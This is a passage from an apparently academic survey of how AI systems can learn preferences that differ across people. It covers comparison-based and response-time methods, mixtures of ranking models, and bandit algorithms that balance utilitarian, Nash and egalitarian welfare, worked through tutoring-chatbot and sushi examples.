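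The company can also compare options that differ less, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. Suppose it tests a change one-tenth as large, worth 0.3 more to supporters and 0.5 less to opponents. This version wins about 49.6% of comparisons, which correctly suggests that the change lowers average utility. Distinguishing 49.6% from 50% takes more than 50,000 comparisons, and the method assumes that a tenth of the change has a tenth of the effect on everyone's utility.

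### When the majority is right

The majority prefers the option with the higher average utility if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for each person whose utility is above the average by some amount, another person's is below it by the same amount. Under symmetry, two options with equal average utility each win half of the comparisons. Making one option better for everyone raises its win rate, so the option with the higher average always wins.

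Aouad and colleagues base their sign estimator on this result. It picks the utility function that correctly predicts the winner in as many comparisons as possible, without fitting the size of each majority. Many economic models assume bell-shaped distributions of tastes, which are symmetric. The distribution among the tutoring company's users is not, because supporters are 3.2 above the average and opponents are 4.8 below it.

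Aouad and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 70% of people value one option 1 unit more than the alternative and the other 30% dislike it intensely. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however much the minority dislikes it. They use this example to criticise standard training, but their own estimator would also pick the majority's option.

They also tested the estimator on simulated users modelled on real people, whose tastes didn't have to be symmetric. Its ranking disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard method. This suggests that moderate asymmetry may do little harm, although simulated users may differ from real ones. Halving the theoretical error bound takes about eight times as many comparisons. Because the estimator recovers only average preferences, it can't show how unequally people would benefit.

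### One comparison per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the utilitarian choice. This doesn't contradict the tutoring company's example, because the paper's model makes stronger assumptions.

In the model, each option is a list of features, such as an answer's length and formality. Each person has a weight for every feature, and their utility from an option is the weighted sum of its features. The squares of each person's weights sum to 1, so people can care about different things but nobody can care more overall than anyone else. The designer can ask about every possible combination of differences in features. In the main version of the model, people answer without mistakes.

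In this method, each person compares two options that differ in a random direction, for instance "longer and slightly less formal". The directions a person would approve of form half of a sphere centred on their type, meaning the weights they give to each feature, so the average of those directions points towards their type. Averaging the approved directions over everyone therefore gives the average type, up to a known constant, and the average type determines the average utility of every option. The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many people.

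In the tutoring company's example, one group's preference has strength 3, the other's has strength 5, and the designer asks only one question. If options had only one feature in the model of Ge and colleagues, everyone's weight would be 1 or −1, so all preferences would be equally strong and the majority would always match the average. With several features, people can feel more or less strongly about a given question. But someone who cares little about one feature must care more about others, and questions about those other features reveal this.

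The result fails if preferences aren't equally strong. Suppose that 60% of people favour an option and 40% oppose it. The average change in utility is 1.8 if supporters gain 5 and opponents lose 3, but −0.2 if supporters gain 3 and opponents lose 5. If nobody makes mistakes, both populations give the same answers. Asking each person unlimited questions that reveal only which option they prefer wouldn't help, because multiplying all of someone's weights by ten never changes their answers.

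Ge and colleagues extend their results to noisy answers, including logistic ones. Everyone's weights must still have the same overall size, and everyone's answers must be equally noisy. Noise makes each answer less informative, so the designer needs answers from more people.

The assumption about questions is also demanding, because a designer would have to generate pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. The researchers treat this as a separate engineering challenge.

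### Two comparisons, or one graded comparison

One comparison per person doesn't reveal how unequally an option would affect people, even when everyone's preferences are equally strong. Suppose half of one population wants long answers and half wants short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another, half want formal answers and half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Any comparison between answers that differ in length, formality or both splits each population evenly. But a very long answer would leave half of the first population badly off, while nobody in the second would mind.

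The designer can distinguish people who care about length from people who care about formality by asking each person two questions. The first is whether they prefer a long formal answer to a short informal one, and the second is whether they prefer a long informal answer to a short formal one. People who care about length pick the long answer both times or the short answer both times. People who care about formality pick one long answer and one short one.

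Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution in their model. The proof uses moments, which are averages across people of products of each person's weights, and which together determine the distribution. Single comparisons identify all the moments with an odd number of factors, such as the average weight or the average cube of a weight. They don't identify those with an even number of factors, such as the average square, which are needed to measure spread. But a product with an even number of factors can always be split into two with an odd number, and pairs of answers from the same person show how those two vary together.

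Learning the finer details this way may take an enormous number of people. For moments with four factors, the upper bound on the number of people grows roughly with the 14th power of the number of features when each person answers two questions, and with the square when each answers four. The number actually needed may be lower. Measuring the average and the spread is much easier, and takes a number of people roughly proportional to the number of features.

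In a graded comparison, people say whether they strongly prefer one option to the other. When the options are a long answer and a short one, half of the population divided over length says yes, and nobody in the population divided over formality does. One graded comparison per person identifies the whole distribution for almost any cut-off between weak and strong preferences, and it identifies the average and the spread for any cut-off.

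Ge and colleagues don't say how many people this would take, because the method fails at certain cut-offs and is unreliable close to them. It also requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strongly". A person who uses the word freely would appear to have stronger preferences.

The average and spread of utilities are enough to estimate Nash welfare if the utilities don't vary too much. When an option's highest utility is at most four times its lowest, these two figures determine its Nash welfare to within about 4%. When the highest is 100 times the lowest, even the first ten moments can leave an error of about 12%. The method doesn't work if anyone's utility might be zero.

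Nash welfare also needs a meaningful zero for each person's utility, but comparisons reveal only differences between options. The model sets the zero by assuming that an option with a value of 0 for every feature is worth nothing to everyone. A designer who doubts this assumption could include "no algorithm" as one of the options people compare.

For egalitarian welfare, the main difficulty is finding rare types. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 0.1% of the population, and even a much larger sample is likely to miss a type that is rare enough. The designer has to assume that very rare types don't exist, decide to ignore them, or search for them deliberately, for example by recruiting people from small groups.

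### Choices among three or more options

A person who picks from three options makes two comparisons at once, which can reveal preferences that separate comparisons don't. Suppose that in a mixed population, all six rankings of x, y and z are equally common, while in a polarised population, half of the people rank them x, y, z and half rank them z, y, x. Both populations split evenly on every pair of options. When people pick from all three, a third of the mixed population chooses each option, but nobody in the polarised population chooses y.

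This matters when choosing a menu, because offering x and z gives everyone in the polarised population their favourite, but any menu of two options leaves out the favourite of a third of the mixed population.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, pairwise comparisons can't show whether people who like one option also tend to like another, but best-of-three choices can. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reach a similar conclusion about three-way preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their work as showing that pairwise answers can mix different groups' preferences in ways that can't be separated without further assumptions.

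If there are three options x, y and z, and people always pick the one they like best from a menu, their choices from different menus reveal the share of people with each ranking. For example, anyone who picks y over z either has y as their favourite or ranks the options x, y, z. The share with the ranking x, y, z is therefore the share who pick y over z minus the share who pick y from all three.

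With four options, even the results for every possible menu can fail to reveal the distribution of rankings. Suppose half of one population has the ranking a, b, c, d and half has b, a, d, c. In another population, half have a, b, d, c and half have b, a, c, d. In both populations, everyone prefers a and b to c and d, half prefer a to b, and half prefer c to d. Every menu therefore gives the same results in both.

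The difference between the two populations may not affect utilitarian welfare for a single choice, but it can affect fairness across several decisions. If an algorithm chooses a over b and then c over d, half of the people in the first population get both of their preferred options and the other half get neither, while everyone in the second population gets one. The designer could tell the populations apart by recording each person's choices from both menus.

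Mistakes make menu choices harder to interpret. If everyone belonged to one Plackett–Luce type, the ratio of people picking y to people picking z would be the same whatever else was on the menu. In the polarised population, this ratio falls from one to zero when x is added, which suggests more than one type. But Mallows errors can also change the ratio, even when everyone has the same tastes.

The most helpful menu may also be uninformative. If the designer helps people by pairing each person's favourite with their last choice, the picks reveal almost nothing about how people value the options in between.

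### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average utility from one comparison per person, without assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choice, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold b in favour of one. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility. If we ignore response times, the probability of choosing an option is a logistic function of that difference.

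In the tutoring company example, this model predicts that the divided population would answer in about half the time the uniform one would take. Opponents of the new style would also take about a third less time than supporters, which shows that the opponents feel more strongly.

The method converts each response time into a number, makes it positive or negative according to the choice, and averages the results. Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth conversion formula gives an average equal to the person's true utility difference, whatever that difference is. Averaging over many people therefore gives the population's average utility difference, even if each person answers only once. The formula requires the threshold b, which the researchers estimate mainly from the fastest responses. As the number of people grows, the estimates of b and of the average utility difference both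 converge to the true values.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They first estimated each participant's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the results. Then they tried to recover this average from smaller, anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from response times was about 4 degrees off the target direction, versus about 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone. Both methods did well on this simple problem with two features, so using response times had little practical benefit.

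The method assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, so someone who is unusually cautious, and therefore takes longer to decide, can appear to have a weaker preference. The experiment is a poor test of this assumption because its target was an average of individual estimates that also ignored differences in caution. Reading speed is another problem when the options are long texts, although the researchers discuss how to adjust for time not spent deciding. They also note that standard datasets for training language models don't include response times.

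The earlier paper *Time will tell* (2018) shows how to combine response times with choice frequencies to infer preferences between options that people never compared directly, without assuming a specific model of noise. This requires a percentile of the response times, since averages aren't enough. The correct percentile depends on how often people chose the option.

### Recovering mixtures of ranking models

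A designer can also assume that the population is a mixture of a few types, whose rankings contain Mallows or Plackett–Luce errors. The designer then fits each type's preferences, error rate and share of the population to the data.

Single comparisons can't always reveal the distribution, however many options there are. If two equally common Plackett–Luce types have exactly opposite utilities, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those utilities are. Aouad and colleagues note that mixtures are often unidentifiable and that estimating them often requires several answers from each person.

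Full rankings contain more information, but can still cover too few options to identify the distribution. Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in 2016 that rankings of four or more options identify a mixture of two Plackett–Luce types, while rankings of three don't. Mixtures of more types generally require longer rankings.

The feedback must also depend on each type's preferences. A Mallows type with an accuracy of φ = 0 ranks the options at random, so no amount of data can reveal its true preferences. If two types have nearly the same preferences, the designer needs a very large sample to estimate their shares.

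Software for fitting mixtures often alternates between estimating which type each person belongs to and updating its estimates of the types. It usually returns an answer even when several mixtures fit equally well, so a good fit does not by itself show that the types are real.

### Error or disagreement

The methods for mixtures separate mistakes from differences in taste by assuming that mistakes follow a known pattern. Without that assumption, one answer or ranking per person isn't enough to separate them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data.

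Suppose 70% of people rank x above y. Perhaps 70% belong to type A, which prefers x, and 30% to type B, which prefers y. Or everyone may belong to type A and answer wrongly 30% of the time. Many combinations of these two explanations also fit. If each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other option, the best lotteries are as follows.

| Error rate | Share of type A | Same answer if asked again | Nash | Egalitarian |
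|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 100% | 70% x, 30% y | 50% x, 50% y |
| 10% | 75% | 82% | 75% x, 25% y | 50% x, 50% y |
| 20% | 83% | 68% | 83% x, 17% y | 50% x, 50% y |
| 30% | 100% | 58% | x | x |

The utilitarian choice is x in every row. The Nash lottery changes gradually, while the egalitarian lottery stays the same until type B disappears and then jumps.

Errors can also change the utilitarian choice when the options are nearly tied. In the original tutoring example, the best style is z if type A's share is just under 55.6% and x if it is higher. If 54% of people say they prefer x to y, a designer who takes 54% as type A's share picks z. But if 20% of the answers are mistakes, type A's true share is 56.7% and the best choice is x.

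The same problem affects the sushi dataset, because it has only one ranking per person. The rankings would look identical whether people had different tastes or all had the same taste and made mistakes in the right proportions. Collecting rankings from more people wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

Even a small amount of error can mislead an egalitarian designer. Suppose all 5,000 people have the same true ranking of five kinds of sushi and make Mallows errors with φ = 1. About 58 of them would rank their favourite last by mistake. A designer who took the rankings at face value would try to protect these people as a minority, although their true tastes are the same as everyone else's.

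The real data don't fit this example, in which about 20% of people would give the most common ranking, compared with 2.5% in the dataset. A single type with φ of about 0.24 would match the 2.5%. The frequencies of the other rankings might rule out that explanation too, but only if we assume that errors follow the Mallows model.

Treating disagreement as error can be just as harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. A designer who dismissed the minority's answers as mistakes could remove information those students depend on.

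Asking the same people twice can help, as the table shows. If 82% of people repeat their first answer and everyone is equally error-prone, the error rate is 10% and type A's share is 75%. The designer could estimate the error rate by asking only a random sample of people twice. This works for mistakes that vary between occasions. If a misleading photograph makes someone rank the same sushi too low every time, their answers will be consistent and the designer could mistake the error for a real preference.

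## Learning the distribution while serving people

When the distribution is unknown at the start, an algorithm must choose in every round between using the option that looks best so far and trying another to learn more about it. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that a gambler chooses between without knowing which pays best.

### Measuring what learning costs

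Suppose the algorithm uses lottery q₁ in round 1, q₂ in round 2, and so on, and a designer who knew the distribution would use q* throughout. If W(q) is the welfare of lottery q, the regret after T rounds is

[W(q*) − W(q₁)] + [W(q*) − W(q₂)] + … + [W(q*) − W(q_T)]

The same formula gives different regret values for different welfare functions. In the original tutoring example, where 70% of users are type A, a chatbot that uses the mixed style z for 100 rounds has a regret of 13 for utilitarian welfare, 4.5 for egalitarian welfare and 1.2 for Nash welfare. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to T, the algorithm never learns to do as well as the informed designer.

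W measures how well the current lottery would serve the population that one-off visitors come from, or how well it serves the members of a fixed group. If users keep returning, a designer can compare what each user gets with what they would have got from an algorithm that recognised their type at once, and then apply the welfare function to the users' average utilities.

### Rotation in place of a lottery

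A fixed group doesn't need a lottery, because the algorithm can switch between options across rounds. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, four of ten people value only the first of two options, and the other six value only the second. The Nash solution uses the first option 40% of the time, which the algorithm can achieve either by drawing lots or by choosing that option in 40% of rounds.

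In the tutoring example, repeating the sequence x, z, z, z gives type A an average of 0.70 and type B 0.375, the same as the Nash lottery. Using y once for every ten rounds of z gives both types 6/11, the same as the egalitarian lottery. Rotation delivers these averages exactly, while a lottery's results vary by chance. Over 100 rounds, the Nash lottery would use x 25 times on average, but there is about a 5% chance that it would use x fewer than 17 times or more than 33.

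Rotation looks bad if the designer applies the welfare function to each round separately. In any round where the chatbot uses x, type B gets nothing, so Nash welfare is zero, even though B averages 0.375 over the whole run.

Fairness in every round is a stricter standard than fairness over the whole run. The average, the geometric mean and the minimum are all concave, so the welfare of people's average utilities over the run is at least as high as the average of each round's welfare. An algorithm with low regret in every round therefore does well over the whole run if preferences stay the same. The reverse doesn't hold, because rotating whom the algorithm favours can be fair over the run but unfair in each round.

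The choice of standard also changes the measured regret from experiments. Suppose the chatbot tests all three styles equally often. If it picks a style uniformly at random each round, the expected utilities are 0.53 and 0.5, and the Nash regret is 0.057 per round. If it tests the styles in a fixed order, the average regret is 0.39 per round, because Nash welfare is zero whenever it uses x or y. Users get nearly the same total utility over the whole run in both cases.

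People can also have similar average satisfaction but an unequal say in the decisions. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, describe two children who both rank the front seat of a car above the back-right seat, and the back-right above the back-left. If one child always sits in the back-right seat while the other alternates between the front and the back-left, their average satisfaction may be similar, but only one ever gets the front seat. The researchers propose giving each of N people control over 1/N of the decisions, which can be used only to choose that person's favourite option.

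In the tutoring example, this rule uses x 70% of the time and y 30% of the time. Type A gets 0.7, as under the Nash lottery, but type B gets 0.3 instead of 0.375. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses in exchange for equal influence. They cite psychological research on how much people value having a voice, including the case of a woman who left court angry after the judge dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her argument. But being heard is different from having one's favourite chosen in a fixed fraction of rounds, so this research only partly supports the rule.

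### How many people to observe

A utilitarian tutoring company should use proofs if type A's share is above 5/9, or about 55.6%. Suppose that the true share is 70% and the company can see each user's type after serving them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the share in a sample of n people falls short of the true share by ε or more to

exp(−2nε²)

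Here ε is 0.7 − 5/9, or about 0.144. With 72 people, the probability that the sample points to the wrong style is below 5%. The bound is conservative because it holds for any share. An approximate calculation for a true share of 70% suggests that about 30 people would be enough.

But the company doesn't know that the true share is 70%. To be confident in its choice, it would want the sample share to exceed 5/9 by at least the margin of error. Under the same inequality, it needs 288 people for a 95% chance of reaching that point.

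Small margins require much larger samples. If the true share were 56%, the bound would require about 76,000 people instead of 72, but using z by mistake would lose only 0.004 units of utility per user, as calculated earlier. When the share is 70%, using z for the first 72 users loses 72 × 0.13, or about 9.4 units of utility in total.

An egalitarian designer needs to find every type. The chance of missing a type with a share of 1% in a sample of n people is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. For a share of 0.1%, the designer needs 2,995 people. Samples of these sizes give only a 95% chance of including at least one person of that type, and one person's noisy answers are weak evidence of what the type wants.

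### Exploring first and then committing

The simplest learning method separates testing from use. For a fixed group, Hossain and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Use each of the K options L times, and record the utility that every member reports.
2. Average these reports to estimate each member's utility for each option.
3. Find the lottery with the highest Nash welfare under the estimates.
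4. Use that lottery for all remaining rounds.

The designer has to balance two losses. The loss from testing is at most K × L, since each test round loses at most 1. The estimates are then off by roughly 1/√L, so the loss from the remaining rounds is about T/√L. The sum is lowest when L is roughly (T/K)^(2/3), which makes regret grow as T^(2/3). For three options and a million rounds, this rule of thumb suggests about 4,800 tests of each option, which together take up 1.4% of all rounds.

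The designer has to know T in advance to choose L. The epsilon-greedy variant avoids this by spreading the tests over the whole run. In round t, it runs a test with a probability that falls as t^(−1/3), and otherwise uses the best lottery under its current estimates. Hossain and colleagues prove that its regret grows at the same rate.

Both methods waste tests on options that are obviously bad, because they test all options equally often.

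### Optimistic estimates

An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm concentrates its tests on options that might still turn out to be good. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, give a version for a fixed group:

1. Try each option once.
2. For each member and option, take the average utility so far and add a margin that shrinks as the option is used more. Cap the result at 1.
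3. Find the lottery that would be best if these optimistic figures were correct.
4. Draw an option from the lottery, record everyone's utility and return to step 2.

If an option's optimistic estimates are about right, using it loses little welfare compared with the best option. If they are much too high, using the option produces data that lowers them, so the algorithm stops using a bad option once it has enough evidence against it.

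Hossain and colleagues had already proved that an optimistic algorithm can keep regret to about √T when Nash welfare is the plain product of utilities. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because with one person the task becomes the ordinary bandit problem, where √T is the known limit. However, their algorithm adds its margin to the welfare of a lottery rather than to each person's estimated utility. This breaks the structure that makes the best lottery easy to compute, and they left open whether an efficient version exists.

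Jones and colleagues solved this by adding the margin to the estimates, which makes step 3 the same problem as finding the best lottery with known preferences. For N people, K options and T rounds, their algorithm's regret is at most about √(NKT) + NK, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten people, three options and a million rounds, this bound is about 5,500, compared with about 16,400 for the earlier algorithm.

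For large groups, these guarantees are weaker than they seem, because the plain product shrinks towards zero as the group grows, which makes most losses look negligible. The proof by Jones and colleagues relies on this effect.

### Why the geometric mean is harder to learn

The geometric mean doesn't shrink in this way as the group grows. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* shows that an optimistic algorithm can learn to maximise it, but that its regret grows as T^((N−1)/N) and no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly.

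| Measure of welfare | Method | Growth of regret | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Explore, then commit | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Product | Optimistic | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Geometric mean, 2 people | Optimistic | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Geometric mean, 10 people | Optimistic | T^(9/10) | 251,000 |

The last column leaves out all other factors, so it compares growth rates and doesn't predict actual losses. For ten people, making the run a thousand times longer only halves the average loss per round.

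The cause is the steep slope of the geometric mean near zero. Suppose nine people have a utility of 1 and the tenth has 0, so the geometric mean is 0. Raising the tenth person's utility to 0.000001 raises the mean to 0.25, and raising it to 0.001 raises the mean to 0.50. Tiny errors in estimating this person's utility can cause large errors in welfare.

The proof of the lower limit uses a case like this. All three options fully satisfy nine members, while the tenth gets nothing from two options and an average of 0.000003 from the third, which satisfies that member three times in a million. If the algorithm spreads a million rounds evenly over the options, it will see one such success on average, which is too little to identify the best option reliably. An informed designer would always use the third option and achieve a geometric mean of 0.28, while an even spread achieves 0.25, a loss of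 about 0.03 per round or 29,000 in total. If welfare is measured by the product instead, the total loss can't exceed 3.

A designer may reasonably doubt that this loss matters, since the tenth member would hardly notice the difference between 0 and 0.000003. The slow rate also disappears if every option gives everyone a reasonable minimum, such as a utility of 0.1. A small change in one of ten people's utilities then changes the geometric mean by at most 0.8 times as much, and an optimistic algorithm can keep regret to about √T. The slow rate is therefore a concern when some options leave someone with almost nothing, as x and y do in the tutoring example.

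The algorithm can safely use a smaller margin in step 2 when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their average is close to 0, because they then can't vary much. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* uses this smaller margin. With a standard margin, its analysis would only guarantee regret of about T^(3/4) for two people, which is about 32,000 after a million rounds, instead of about 1,000 with the smaller margin.

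### When each round has its own utilities

The results so far assume that each person's utility for an option varies around a fixed average. In the adversarial version of the problem, utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the designer applies the welfare function to what people would get in each round. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* proves that, in this setting, no algorithm that sees only the results of the option it used can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

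The proof has two people and two options. One person is always fully satisfied. The other gets 1 or 0 from each option, with the following probabilities in two possible worlds.

| Options that satisfy the second person | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 30% |
| Only the first | 10% | 20% |
| Only the second | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 20% |

In both worlds, the first option succeeds 40% of the time and the second 50% of the time. An algorithm that sees the result of only one option per round therefore gets the same data in both. But the lottery with the highest average Nash welfare uses the first option 20% of the time in World 1 and 31% of the time in World 2, so any such algorithm keeps losing welfare in at least one world.

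Utilitarian welfare depends only on the averages, so the second option is best in both worlds. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, depends on how often the options succeed or fail together. The algorithm never observes this, so the same impossibility applies.

The problem goes away if the algorithm learns after every round what each option would have given each person. It can then limit regret to about √(KT) for any concave welfare function that never falls when somebody gains, such as the average, the geometric mean or the minimum. This bound doesn't depend on the number of people. If at least one person in every round is indifferent between the options, regret for the geometric mean can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. Some systems could collect this information, for example by asking office workers each evening how they would have felt at each thermostat setting, but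 a medical system couldn't get it by asking patients, because they can't report how an alternative treatment would have worked.

### Learning to protect the worst-off

Estimates of the worst-off type's utility tend to be too low. Suppose ten types each get 0.5 from an option, and the designer estimates each type's utility from 25 yes-or-no answers. Each estimate is typically off by about 0.1 in either direction. These errors cancel out in the average, but the estimated minimum is simply the lowest of the ten estimates, which is about 0.35. With 100 types, it would be about 0.25.

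An egalitarian designer who trusted these figures would reject the option for one with a well-documented 0.4 for everyone. An option the algorithm has rarely used is especially likely to look bad, and if the algorithm then stops using it, it never corrects the error.

Optimistic estimates solve this problem. With ten types and 25 answers from each, all ten estimates are within about 0.35 of their true values with at least 95% probability. Adding this margin to every estimate before taking the minimum gives about 0.70, so the algorithm keeps testing the option. With 2,500 answers per type, the margin falls to 0.035. A designer who wants to promise users a minimum should subtract the margin instead of adding it.

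For a fixed group, the minimum utility is easier to learn than the geometric mean. It never changes by more than the largest change in any one person's utility, so it has no steep region. An optimistic algorithm can keep egalitarian regret to about √(KT), which depends on the size of the group only through a logarithm. With one-off visitors, the hard part is finding rare types at all.

A designer can also maximise the average while guaranteeing each person a minimum, as in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025). If the tutoring company guarantees every type at least 0.375, the best lottery uses x a quarter of the time and z otherwise, which is also the Nash lottery. The paper measures lost welfare and broken guarantees separately, which is necessary because an algorithm that ignores the guarantees can achieve a higher average than the best lottery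 that meets them, and so have negative welfare regret.

### Matching people with each other

Some algorithms match two groups of people, such as freelancers and clients, and have to learn what both sides want. *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Hosseini and Zhang, 2024) studies this problem for utilitarian welfare and for the utility of the worst-off participant, which it calls Rawlsian welfare. It considers only stable matchings, in which no freelancer and client would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

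One of their examples has four participants on each side and four stable matchings.

| Matching | Each freelancer gets | Each client gets | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for freelancers | 3.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Rawlsian | 2.5 | 1.7 or 1.8 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Utilitarian | 1.5 | 3.0 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Best for clients | 0.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 0.5 |

The standard method for finding a stable matching produces one of the two extremes, depending on which side makes the proposals.

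Hosseini and Zhang's algorithm runs in stages. In each stage, everyone first tries every possible partner a few times. The algorithm then computes the best stable matching from the resulting estimates and uses it for a period twice as long as the one before. With N participants on each side, regret over T rounds grows as N² log T for utilitarian welfare and N log T for Rawlsian welfare.

Log T grows far more slowly than √T, but the logarithmic bounds apply to a market with fixed gaps between people's preferences, and they become very large if the gaps are small. The √T bounds for groups hold however small the gaps are. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) also reaches a nearly logarithmic rate for egalitarian welfare, in a problem where the algorithm assigns an option to each person and maximises the expected reward of the worst-off.

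### Weaker feedback and limited communication

Most of these methods need people to report their utilities as numbers. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) studies a fixed group whose members only say which of two options they prefer. It defines a member's utility for an option as twice the probability that the member picks it over their favourite. For example, if type A users like proofs best but pick the mixed style over proofs 30% of the time, the mixed style's utility for them is 0.6.

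To estimate these probabilities, the algorithm has to compare other options with each member's favourite, even if that favourite is terrible for everyone else. To learn how much type B likes the mixed style, the chatbot must show worked examples, which are worthless to type A. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that this makes regret grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) when Nash welfare is the product of utilities, and they give algorithms that match this rate up to logarithmic factors. Existing algorithms that learn from a single person's comparisons achieve regret of order log T. The result depends on their definition of utility, which treats inconsistent choices as weak preferences.

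Learning may also be slower if no central system collects everyone's reports. In Wang and Xu (2026), *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, each member makes its own choices and exchanges estimates with neighbours over an unreliable network. The upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) when the goal is Nash welfare, and as √T when the goal is only to avoid options that are worse than another in every respect. Wang and Xu attribute the difference to fairness, but the bounds are for particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might reduce it.

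### Fairness across a sequence of visitors

"Nash regret" usually refers to a different problem, from *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, where the society is a sequence of visitors with the same tastes. Nash regret is the expected reward of the best option minus the geometric mean of the visitors' expected rewards. It is an average loss per visitor, so it should fall towards zero as the number of visitors, T, grows.

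The paper gives an algorithm whose Nash regret is at most about √(k log T / T) for k options, or 0.006 for three options and a million visitors, ignoring constants. This is close to the best possible, because a geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average, so the lower bounds on average regret also apply to Nash regret. The rate is much better than T^((N−1)/N) for a fixed group, but the two can't be compared directly, because an algorithm serving a fixed group has to balance conflicting tastes, while this one only has to find one good option without treating early visitors too badly.

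Because the geometric mean uses expected rewards, random tests are much better than planned ones. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0. If the algorithm is certain to give the first visitor the worthless option, the geometric mean for the whole run is 0. If it tosses a coin for each of the first 100 visitors, their expected rewards are 0.5 each, and the geometric mean over a million visitors can still be 0.9999.

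*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) instead calculates the geometric mean from the options that visitors actually receive, then averages over the possible runs. The coin toss no longer helps, since someone will almost certainly get the worthless option. Ghosh's algorithm tests the options in turn before switching to an optimistic rule, and it has guarantees that hold with high probability in a single run. Harsanyi's critics and supporters had the same disagreement about whether to judge fairness before or after a lottery.

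*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) simplifies the method. It finds that an almost standard optimistic algorithm is enough, although the original paper argued that the standard one fails. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) is part of a line of work that extends the method from the geometric mean to other power means, and to options described by their features.

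If visitors have different types, the geometric mean over a long sequence approaches the Nash welfare used in the tutoring example, because each type i appears in a fraction pᵢ of the rounds and its expected utility has that weight in the mean. The published bounds were proved assuming that everyone has the same tastes, so they don't automatically extend to this case.

### A starting guess that improves with each user

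When users return, the algorithm can learn about each person as well as about the population. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, does this with probabilities. Suppose the algorithm knows that type A users find proofs helpful 80% of the time, that type B users find them helpful 30% of the time, and that 70% of users are type A. It handles a new user as follows:

1. Start with a 70% probability that the user is type A.
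2. Draw a type at random according to the current probabilities, and use that type's favourite style.
3. Update the probabilities with the user's response, and return to step 2.

If the user finds a proof unhelpful, the probability of type A falls from 70% to 40%, and after a second unhelpful proof it falls to 16%. The algorithm will then mostly use worked examples, but will still try proofs occasionally in case the user was unlucky.

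Researchers call this situation a latent bandit when the characteristics of each type are known but the current user's type is not. If the shares are also unknown, the algorithm has to learn them too. In Meta-Thompson sampling, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible starting guesses with a probability for each. For each new user, it draws one guess, applies the three steps above, and uses the session's results to update the probabilities. The chatbot method of Puech and colleagues follows the same principle.

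Suppose the algorithm starts with no information about type A's share of users, and sessions are long enough to reveal each user's type. After 100 users, of whom 70 are type A, its 95% range for the share is about 61% to 79%. After 1,000 users in the same proportions, the range is about 67% to 73%. If sessions are short, the algorithm should not count each user as the type their response suggests, because that would put type A's share at 65%. That is the proportion of all users who would find proofs helpful on the first try, made up of 80% of type A users and 30% of type B users. The algorithm has to correct for the type B users, and (0.65 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) gives the right share of 70%.

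A better starting guess helps users on average but can harm the minority. With a 50/50 guess, each type has a 50% chance of getting its favourite style first. With the correct guess that 70% of users are type A, type A's chance rises to 70% and type B's falls to 30%, while the average rises from 50% to 58%. It also takes more responses to identify type B users. An egalitarian designer might therefore start every session with a 50/50 guess, even after learning the true shares.

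### Who bears the cost of exploration

Regret adds up everyone's losses, so it doesn't show how the losses from learning are divided among people. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies this division when everyone has the same preferences. Two users consult an app every day, one after the other, and the app recommends one of two options to each. Each option's quality is a random number between 0 and 1 that stays the same all day, like the quality of a restaurant's daily special. The app sends the earlier user to the first option. The later user gets the same option if its quality is at least 1/2, and the second option otherwise.

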